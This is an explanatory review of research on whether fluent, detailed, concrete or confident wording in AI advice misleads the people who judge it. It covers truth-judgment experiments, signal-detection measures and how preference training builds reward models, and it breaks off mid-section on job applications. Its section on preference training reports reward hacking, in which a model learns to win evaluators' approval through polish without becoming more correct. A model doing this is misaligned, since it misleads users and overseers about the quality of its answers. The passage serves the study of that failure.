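# Do specificity and fluency in AI advice mislead human judges of its quality?

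## What separates good advice from advice that sounds good?

People now ask chatbots for advice on matters from health to business. They usually have to judge the answer before finding out whether it was right, often with little to go on except the answer itself. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have studied how the wording of advice affects judgments of its quality. Their findings also matter for training AI systems, because developers use such judgments to decide which answers a system should give.

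Suppose a small software firm has 1,000 customers, who each pay $50 a month and cost $30 a month to serve. The owner asks two chatbots whether a 20 per cent price cut would raise profit. One replies that the cut would probably cost more than it brings in, and suggests trying it on a few customers first. The other recommends launching the cut on 1 March with an email to former trial users. It predicts 300 new customers by June, and concludes that 30 per cent growth will more than pay for a 20 per cent cut. The second answer is far more detailed, but it is wrong even if its forecast is right. The firm now makes a profit of $20 per customer, or $20,000 a month. After the cut, it would make $10 on each of 1,300 customers, or $13,000. The mistake is easy to miss because revenue would rise slightly, from $50,000 to $52,000.

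### Fluency, specificity, concreteness and confidence

The two answers differ in at least four ways: fluency, specificity, concreteness and expressed confidence. Fluency is how easy a text is to read because of its grammar, structure and natural phrasing. Specificity is how much a statement commits to, for example by giving steps, numbers, dates or causes. Concreteness is how easy the wording is to picture, compared with more abstract wording of the same content. Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds, which may differ from how likely it is to be right.

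Psychologists mostly study fluency as the reader's experience of ease or difficulty. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021), a review of this work, lists some sources of ease that belong to the message, such as its complexity and coherence. Others are unrelated to its content, such as the print font, the contrast between letters and background, and how tired the reader is. An editor could make the price-cut plan much harder to read by mangling its grammar, without changing any of its dates or figures.

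Specificity and concreteness are easy to confuse. In the glossary *What we mean when we say semantic*, 95 per cent of the experts consulted endorsed a definition of concreteness as the extent to which a word or concept evokes sensory experience, including awareness of one's own body. Linguists define specificity as a word's place in a hierarchy of categories. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, repeats an illustration from research on metaphor: "tree" and "black oak" are equally concrete, but "black oak" is more specific, while "ponder" is more specific than "think" and just as abstract. The same distinction applies to whole sentences of advice. "Retention will rise by 4.5 percentage points by the third quarter" commits its author to much more than "Customers will be queuing round the block", but it is harder to picture.

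Experimenters can also change one feature of the wording while keeping the claim the same. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, told some participants that the Roe River "flows into" the Missouri and others that it "is a tributary of" the Missouri. Both wordings state the same fact, but the first is more concrete. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had language models present the same answer in nine ways, combining three levels of expressed confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with three lengths.

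Ordinary chatbot answers mix these features together, and people who grade the answers have trouble judging each criterion separately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. They frequently conflated correctness with relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether evidence supports the answer). A high score for correctness may therefore reflect something else the evaluator liked.

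### What it means to mislead

To tell whether wording has misled someone, researchers need ground truth, an independent answer or outcome to check the judgment against. A feature of wording misleads if it raises ratings while correctness stays the same. It also misleads if it weakens discrimination, which is how well a judge's ratings separate correct from incorrect advice. Either effect can occur without the other.

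Research on false news makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two classes of things apart. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, point out that people may accept false claims because they cannot tell true from false, or because they accept most claims of any sort. The index d′ measures the ability to tell true from false, and c measures the threshold for acceptance. (They add a third factor, leniency towards claims that fit one's own beliefs.) The two indices can change independently. In one study they describe, Americans applied a much higher threshold when deciding whether to share political items than when judging whether the items were true, but their sharing decisions separated true from false no better than chance.

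To measure both faults, an experimenter needs a 2 × 2 design, with right and wrong advice each written in a plain and a polished style. Henderson and colleagues used this design with 52 trivia statements, half of them true, each in a concrete and an abstract version. Participants saw one version of each statement and rated its truth from 1 to 6. The effect of wording was much smaller than in the 2010 experiment that the team was repeating. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a chatbot experiment with a similar structure. It varied whether a response was correct and the cues to factual accuracy that accompanied it, and participants rated accuracy before they saw the right answer.

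Some studies use only false items, so they cannot show whether a person falls for falsehoods in particular or believes everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain this problem in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* and recommend measuring discernment, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones.

### A worked example with 200 answers

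Suppose we have 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, each written in a plain and a polished version. Judges either approve an answer as right or reject it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approve. The invented figures below show the verdicts on the plain versions, then two ways polish might change them.

| Version | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | Overall approval | Discernment | Wrong verdicts |
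|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points | 70 of 200 |
| Polished, equal lift | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points | 70 of 200 |
| Polished, lift mainly to wrong answers | 62% | 48% | 55% | 14 points | 86 of 200 |

When approval rises equally for right and wrong answers, overall approval and the false positive rate both rise by ten points, and judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not change. When the increase goes mainly to wrong answers, that ability falls by more than half. Overall approval is 55 per cent in both cases, so a company that tracked only approval could not distinguish between them.

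Other measures of discrimination show the same pattern. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts it equals (1 + H − F) / 2, where H is the share of right answers approved and F is the false positive rate. The AUC is 0.65 both for the plain versions and after the equal lift, and 0.57 after the unequal lift. The corresponding values of d′ are 0.78 and 0.36.

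Raising approval of good and bad answers equally may still do harm. Judges now miss ten fewer good answers but accept ten more bad ones, which is worse overall for a business owner whom one bad plan could ruin. Discernment weights the two kinds of error equally, and Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they accept that weighting. Discernment can also fall without any rise in ratings. If judges found the polished right answers glib and approved only 45 of them, but still approved 30 of the wrong ones, discernment would halve to 15 points.

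In an experiment with models that are now several generations old, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount. AUC, which measures how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the answer. They interpreted this difference as evidence of no real change.

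People can struggle to tell good advice from bad even when it comes with almost no prose. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI gave only a choice or a probability, without an explanation. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted it in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. On these tasks people also relied on AI advice too little overall, so accepting it more readily would sometimes have helped them.

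Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. To measure miscalibration, Steyvers and colleagues sort ratings into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A judge who gave each of the 200 answers a 50 per cent chance of being right would have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.5.

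Cue validity is how strongly a visible feature of advice is associated with its quality. Polish has no cue validity among the 200 answers, because every answer, right or wrong, has both a polished and an unpolished version. It may have some outside an experiment, because advisers who check their figures may also take care over their sentences. If so, readers have some reason to treat polish as a sign of quality.

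### How preferences train a model

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps.

The first is to collect comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts scores into probabilities. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

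P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The probability that an answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, optimisation, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

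In this procedure, correctness affects an answer's score only through its effect on people's choices. Suppose people choose the more polished of two equally correct answers 73 per cent of the time. The fitted scores will then give polish a bonus of about one point. If correctness adds only half a point and the two effects are additive, a polished wrong answer will outscore a plain correct one by half a point and win 62 per cent of their comparisons. The optimiser would then raise the score more by adding polish than by correcting the error.

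*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether human evaluators with limited time approve it, and what score it gets from an automatic stand-in for those evaluators. Optimisation acts directly on the score, which can rise without any improvement in what its designers wanted to measure. This is called reward hacking. People can catch it when the resulting answers look bad. It is harder to catch when human approval rises with the score but correctness does not, a pattern that Wen and colleagues found in two small models.

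Rankings of chatbots by human votes have a related problem. Some organisations that publish them use style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what people would prefer if answers did not differ in length or formatting. The analyst adds separate terms to the formula for those differences, so that their effects are estimated separately from the scores a and b.

### Why strategic advice is the hard case

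The price-cut plan contained an arithmetic error that anyone with a calculator could find. Many business questions can't be checked this way. Strategic advice is about decisions with no answer key, where success depends on many factors and takes time to become clear. Examples are whether to enter a new market and which of two products to drop.

When the results of advice are delayed, people lack feedback that might teach them whom to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers argued for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the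 adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent. Participants had only five conversations of at most five minutes each, and people with long experience of a subject might do better. But the researchers could show participants the correct answers, whereas the owner of a firm has no known answer to check advice against when choosing a strategy.

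Even when the result is known, luck has affected it. Suppose sound plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and poor plans 40 per cent. If an owner thought a plan was equally likely to be sound or poor, and it then succeeds, the owner should raise the probability that it was sound from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

The owner also never sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. If the firm cuts its price and profit falls in a year when a large competitor enters the market, the owner would need to know what profit the firm would have made that year at the old price, which might have been even lower. For the 200 answers, the experimenter knew which were right before any judge saw them, and calculating the false positive rate and discernment requires that knowledge. A researcher studying strategic advice can still count approvals, but needs a substitute for ground truth, such as expert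 assessments or the average results of many firms that followed different plans, to tell whether the judges approved the right advice.

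## Why do people read fluency, detail and confidence as signs of truth?

Many experiments on wording and belief use trivia such as "Osorno is in Chile", because people who don't know whether a statement is true have to judge it by something else, like how easy it is to read.

The experiments use different rating scales, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations. The measures d and g divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve and g is 0.37, a random rating from the higher group will be above a random rating from the lower group about 60 per cent of the time. When each participant sees both kinds of wording, researchers often use dz instead, which divides the average difference between each person's two ratings by the spread of those differences. A dz of 0.48 means that about 68 per cent of people show a difference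 in the expected direction. A dz of 0.1 means that 54 per cent do, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Easy reading

According to the processing-fluency account, people notice how easily they take in a statement and treat that ease as a sign of truth. They are worse at telling whether the ease came from the content, for example because the claim fits what they already know, or from something irrelevant, such as how legible the print is.

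In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem more true when they are easier to read, changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones significantly more often. The effect was small (d = 0.13).

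Repetition is a much more common way of making a statement easier to process. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, and after correcting for this, the team estimated an effect size of g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

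The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not reliable once the team accounted for other features of the studies. This resembles the example of the 200 answers, where the lift was equal.

Most of the 182 studies had some risk of bias, usually because the researchers had not preregistered their plans. But the low-risk studies did not give significantly different results, and a preregistered replication also found that repetition makes statements seem truer. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, 296 people gave new trivia an average truth rating of 2.80 and repeated trivia 2.95 (dz = 0.26). For conspiracy claims, dz was 0.18.

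Repetition has less influence in some circumstances. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 for news headlines, against 0.41 for ordinary statements. The effect fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when people had judged the truth of the statements on first seeing them. It may also weaken with time. For a doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth*, Henderson (2021) tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew. The meta-analysis shows no steady decline, but the studies it compares differ in many other ways.

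Repetition affects how true a statement seems more than clear print does. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied both at once. They repeated the content of trivia statements in different words, so that the meaning was familiar but the sentence was not, and displayed the statements in high or low contrast. In their first experiment, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 points on a six-point scale and high contrast raised them by 0.10. In the second, the figures were 0.82 and 0.24. Contrast had by far the larger effect when people rated how pretty the statements looked. Vogel and colleagues concluded that people use whichever sort of ease seems relevant to the question, which for truth is mainly how easily they grasp the meaning.

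Some psychologists think that ease of reading makes a statement seem truer mainly when it comes as a change. Readers soon get used to a clear font, but they notice a clear sentence after several faint ones. In a 2008 experiment, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that high contrast made a statement seem truer only if the preceding statements had been in low contrast. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) did not replicate this finding in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, but neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected their truth ratings. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast itself may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

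Research on repetition gives somewhat better support to the idea that relative ease matters. Dechêne and colleagues reported in 2009 that repeated statements seemed truer when they were mixed with new ones, but not when every statement on the list was a repeat. If that is right, experiments in which one group sees only repeats and another sees only new statements should find little effect. Ye and colleagues put the effect in such experiments at 0.17, compared with 0.38 when each person saw both. But the 0.17 figure rests on only five estimates and has a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so the comparison is inconclusive.

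Psychologists also disagree about whether repeated statements seem true because they are easier to process. According to the main rival explanation, referential theory, a statement seems true when its ideas fit together with what is already in memory, and repetition strengthens the links between them. Researchers can test the two explanations by showing people a statement and then a similar one that contradicts it. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, described by Vogel and colleagues, reading that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera helped people to process the claim that *Falstaff* was, but made them less inclined to believe it. If ease alone made statements seem true, they should have been more inclined to believe it. Other results support the fluency explanation. For example, reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open can make people more willing to accept, later, that they sleep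 with their eyes closed. Vogel and colleagues suggest that the two theories partly describe the same thing, since ease of understanding includes how readily a claim fits existing knowledge.

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. In a 2007 study by Unkelbach, participants first saw false statements in easily legible type and true ones in faint type. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements *less* likely to be true than new ones. This suggests that people trust ease because, in their experience, statements that are easy to process have usually been true.

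None of these experiments varied the quality of the prose. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) came closest in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, with a study of wording that readers have met many times in other contexts. In about six billion words of online news and magazine text, they found that "more than" and "over" usually come before larger numbers than "less than" and "under" do. They then asked a small group to estimate the answers to eight factual questions, and used the middle estimates to write statements. If the middle estimate was 80 per cent, about half of people should think the true figure was higher and half lower, so "more than 80 per cent" and "less than 80 per cent" should be equally believable. But 329 other people were more likely to accept statements with the more common combination of words, such as "more than" with a large percentage.

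However, the common combinations are also more specific. "More than 80 per cent" leaves a range of 20 points and "less than 80 per cent" a range of 80, so participants may have been responding to the precision of the claim. Zhang and Schwarz therefore ran another study in which they told participants that the number was arbitrary and came from their own postcode. Nobody could take such a number as a sign of the author's knowledge, yet the familiar combinations still seemed truer. This is reasonable evidence that familiar phrasing itself makes claims seem truer, at least in single sentences.

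### Concrete wording

The evidence on concreteness once looked just as promising. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke published four experiments comparing concrete and abstract wordings of trivia statements. The concrete versions mostly used verbs for visible actions, like "flows into" in the statement about the Roe River. In the first two experiments, people judged the concrete statements more likely to be true, and in the second, this was linked to how vivid the statements seemed. In the third, the advantage was stronger among people the experimenters had first put in a concrete frame of mind. In the fourth, it was stronger for statements in the foreground of a landscape photograph than in the background.

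The first experiment had only 46 participants. It estimated an effect of dz = 0.48, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.78, so the true effect could have been anywhere from modest to large. Even so, other researchers built on the result in studies of political persuasion, voting and eyewitness testimony.

Henderson and colleagues repeated this first experiment twice in a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect data. They made each sample large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect about half the size of the original.

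| Experiment | People analysed | Concrete wording (mean, 1–6) | Abstract wording (mean, 1–6) | dz (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2010 | 46 | – | – | 0.48 (0.19 to 0.78) |
| Replication in classrooms | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| Replication online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |

Neither replication found a statistically significant difference, and both confidence intervals exclude an effect half as large as the original. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The classroom results were 3.45 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of the original size. For the online results, the ratio was only 1.95, which is weak evidence for no effect.

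Failed replications often lead to arguments about whether the new study matched the original. Here, the original study's first author advised on the plan and checked the translated statements. At his suggestion, the team also replaced items about places near Switzerland with items about places near the British and American participants, in case distant places weakened the effect. The results hardly changed.

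A very small effect remains possible, since both estimates are slightly above zero. But a difference of 0.03 points on a six-point scale would rarely change anyone's mind about a claim. The replications also tested only single sentences of trivia, and a page of vivid advice might work differently. For now, the 2010 experiments are weak evidence that concreteness by itself misleads people. When a concrete plan persuades better than an abstract one, this may well be because it also contains more detail.

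### Added detail

Each detail added to a forecast gives it another way to be wrong. In the notation of probability,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

If a plan needs all five of its independent steps to succeed, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the plan has a 59 per cent chance of working. Each further step would lower that chance, yet people often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a more general one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman described this error, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983.

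In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second. That cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained the mistake by resemblance. Linda's description sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the second option more like her.

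Some critics thought the students had understood "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57 per cent still made it.

Another of their experiments is closer to business advice. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe even though adding an event made it less probable. Neither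 group saw the other's question, so nobody could spot the contradiction by comparing the two. People who receive a single detailed plan also have no simpler version to compare it with.

The conjunction fallacy depends a good deal on how the question is put. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* mentions critics who argued that presenting problems differently might be enough to remove such biases. Tversky and Kahneman had found some support for this. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent of respondents made the same mistake. Counting people seems to make it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

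Details can also affect belief in a witness, even when they have nothing to do with the point at issue. In experiments that Bell and Loftus published in 1988 and 1989, mock jurors read summaries of a criminal trial. In one version a witness remembered someone buying "Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi", and in the other only "a few store items". Details like these influenced judgments of guilt, apparently because jurors took them as a sign that the witness had been paying attention and had a good memory. Here the detail makes its source seem better informed, whereas in the Linda problem it makes the story fit better.

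Precise numbers may work in a similar way. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people treated estimates in finer units, such as "365 days" rather than "1 year", as more precise and had more confidence in them. They attributed this to the rules of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker will be no more exact than he or she has grounds to be, so they infer that the speaker has grounds for an exact figure. The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt the speaker's cooperation. If they are right, "retention will rise by 4.5 percentage points" sounds better informed than "about 5" because listeners assume that a careful speaker worked out the 4.5.

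### Expressed confidence

People make a similar inference from how sure an adviser sounds. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various shares were to rise. One adviser's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

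Confidence can persuade people even when they can't hear or see the person expressing it. In an experiment reported in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, pairs of people had to agree on an answer when one held stronger evidence than the other. The confidence heuristic worked about as well when they communicated by computer as when they met face to face, which suggests that people convey confidence mostly through words. In that experiment, though, following the more confident partner made sense, because members with strong evidence were much readier to speak first.

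A confident adviser loses more credibility from a visible mistake than an unconfident one does. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge witnesses who differed in confidence. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the second experiment, which concerned a car accident, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see how well the two match in a particular person. Adults make this adjustment, but the five- and six-year-olds in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* did not. They considered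 confidence and accuracy, but not how well the two matched.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied when confidence helps an adviser and when it hurts. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with a chance of winning money for accuracy. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then offered an estimate. The experimenters made the adviser either right or wrong on every photograph in the first stage, and either highly confident (95 per cent on average) or not (30 per cent). They measured influence as the share of the gap between the participant's first guess and the advice that the participant then closed. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 164 would score 0.7.

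In the first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each guess. With this feedback, confidence raised an accurate adviser's credibility from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale and lowered an inaccurate adviser's from 2.84 to 2.23. Confidence had no significant effect on how far people followed the advice, but accuracy did. People moved their guesses 0.84 of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 0.54 of the way towards that of inaccurate ones.

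The second study had 377 participants and compared three conditions. Participants who got free feedback behaved much like those in the first study. Those who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards advice from a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards advice from an unconfident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to this group, because they had no way of knowing it.

The remaining participants could trade one lottery ticket for feedback. Only 35 per cent of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to look for evidence that might have shown it was unjustified. Participants who never got feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 of the way towards unconfident ones. Among those who did get feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect. Because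 participants chose whether to get feedback, this comparison does not prove that feedback made the difference, but it agrees with the results of the other two conditions, to which the experimenters assigned people at random.

Some people distrust high confidence even without seeing any errors. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident forecasters more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed highly certain. Advisers could also seem more expert if their confidence varied between predictions. A reader who knows that markets are hard to predict may think that an adviser who claims 95 per cent confidence doesn't understand this difficulty.

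### Which effects have the strongest evidence?

The table ranks the effects by how strong the evidence is that they exist, so a large effect found in a few old experiments appears below a small one that has been replicated many times.

| Rank | Effect | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated statements seem truer | 182 studies, a correction for bias and a preregistered replication |
| 2 | Added detail makes a scenario seem more probable | Many researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy, but its frequency varies greatly with the question |
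| 3 | Confident advisers are more persuasive when nobody can see their errors | Similar results with shares, witnesses and weight guesses, mostly from students |
| 4 | Trivial details and precise numbers make a source seem better informed | A plausible mechanism but few experiments |
| 5 | Clear print makes statements seem truer | Small effects in some studies and none in the most recent pair |
| 6 | Concrete verbs make statements seem truer | Two large replications found no significant effect |

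My ranking of detail above confidence is debatable. I based it on how easy the Linda problem is to reproduce, but participants in that problem judge a probability, and nobody gives them advice. The confidence experiments are closer to consulting a chatbot, particularly the condition in which Sah and colleagues withheld feedback.

The repetition effect at the top of the table may also matter least within a single answer, since a chatbot rarely makes the same claim twice in one reply. It could matter more if the same recommendation recurs over weeks of use. Detail and confident wording can appear in the first answer a person reads. Testing their influence there requires experiments that change the wording of AI advice without changing its substance.

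## Is it a mistake to prefer specific, fluent advice?

Advice has to be specific before anyone can act on it. "Review your pricing" doesn't tell the owner of the software firm what to do, whereas "cut the price by 20 per cent on 1 March" does. A specific claim is also easier to check. The detailed plan for the price cut predicted 30 per cent growth, which is far too little, because the firm would have to double its customers to earn what it does now. If the chatbot had written only that growth would "more than pay for" the cut, the owner would have had to guess how much growth it meant.

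People can therefore want detail for good reasons, without being misled by it. It is harder to say whether detail should also make them more inclined to *believe* the advice, and the answer depends on who or what wrote it.

### Accuracy and informativeness

A vague estimate is more likely to be right than a precise one, but it is less useful to the person who asked. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), studied how people weigh accuracy against usefulness. They gave people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the true number was 159. Only the wide range contains 159, yet 90 per cent of people thought the narrow one was better.

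Yaniv and Foster explained this with a model in which listeners dislike both error and vagueness. In a simple version, each estimate gets a penalty:

penalty = |t − m| / g + α × f(g)

Here t is the true answer, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first term, the normalised error, is the size of the miss relative to the precision the adviser claimed. The function f(g) rises as the range gets wider, and α measures how much the listener minds vagueness.

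The middle of the narrow range, 145, is 14 away from the truth, so its normalised error is 14/10 = 1.4. The middle of the wide range, 175, is 16 away, so its normalised error is 16/250 = 0.06. If f is the natural logarithm, the penalties are 1.4 + 2.3α and 0.06 + 5.5α, and the narrow range has the lower penalty whenever α is above about 0.42. The preference for the narrow range looks less odd given that its middle is slightly closer to the truth. Someone who needed a single number, for example to order a chair for each delegation, would have done a little better with the narrow range even though it excludes the true value.

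The model also penalises false precision. The ranges "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" miss the truth by almost the same amount, but the miss is 1.45 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second. However, listeners need to know the true answer to apply this penalty, and people who ask for advice usually know only how precise the estimate is. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) points out that advisers get credit for being informative immediately, but for being accurate only later.

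Still, precision can be a sign of knowledge. In the 1997 paper, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions and chose how precise to make each answer, for example by naming a century, a decade or an exact year. When they chose the most precise level, 56 per cent of their answers were right, compared with about 5 per cent if they had used it for every question. They had mostly kept exact answers for questions they knew something about, so a listener would have had good reason to take an exact answer seriously.

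The students were much worse at judging how wide a range they needed. Another 43 students were asked for ranges they were 95 per cent sure of, and only 43 per cent of these ranges contained the truth. The median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster thought that people avoid such wide ranges because they are useless to a listener. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern similarly argue that a narrow guess need not be overconfident. If someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump" is a more informative answer than "Trump or DeSantis", even though it is less likely to be right. This is a fair defence of someone who is guessing because a friend asked, but it is less convincing for people who have just been told to be right 95 per cent of the time.

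Precision is also a poorer guide when the adviser knows very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be. Those with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, because any answer they were sure of would have been too vague to be worth giving. People could avoid this problem when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

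### How far should detail change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if one knows how common detail is in good and bad advice. Suppose that half of all business plans are good, and that 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones are detailed. Then

P(good given detailed) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73.

A reader who thought a plan had a 50 per cent chance of being good should raise this to about 73 per cent on seeing that it is detailed. The size of the change depends on the ratio of 80 to 30, which measures the cue validity of detail, and on the starting probability. If only one plan in ten were good, detail would raise the probability from 10 to 23 per cent.

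If an AI writes up the plans and puts plenty of detail into 95 per cent of both the good and the bad ones, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the AI writes up half of the good plans and half of the bad ones.

| Who writes the plans | Good plans with detail | Bad plans with detail | Chance that a detailed plan is good | Chance that a plain plan is good |
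|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Half people, half AI | 87.5% | 62.5% | 58% | 25% |
| AI | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

In the mixed case, detail loses most of its value as evidence that a plan is good, but a lack of detail is still almost as strong a sign as before that a plan is bad. People wrote nine in ten of the plans that lack detail, and when people leave out detail, their plans are usually bad.

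A reader who approves every detailed plan has a false positive rate of 30 per cent in the first row and 95 per cent in the last, though the reader has not become more gullible.

These percentages are invented, and some real features of wording, such as concreteness, may never have had much cue validity. Researchers have long hoped concreteness could distinguish honest texts from deceptive ones, on the theory that liars lack real experiences to describe. *Detecting deceptive communication through linguistic concreteness* (2019) tested eight automatic measures of concreteness on six collections of true and false texts, including hotel reviews and weekend plans. The measures could separate true texts from false ones better than chance. But whether concrete wording pointed to truth or to deception varied with the measure and the setting, so a reader could not safely treat it as a sign of either.

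### What happened to job applications

Tailored job applications are a better test, because researchers can compare what applicants wrote with how well they later did the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. The records came from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a price and a written proposal. Employers there have little time to choose. About 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

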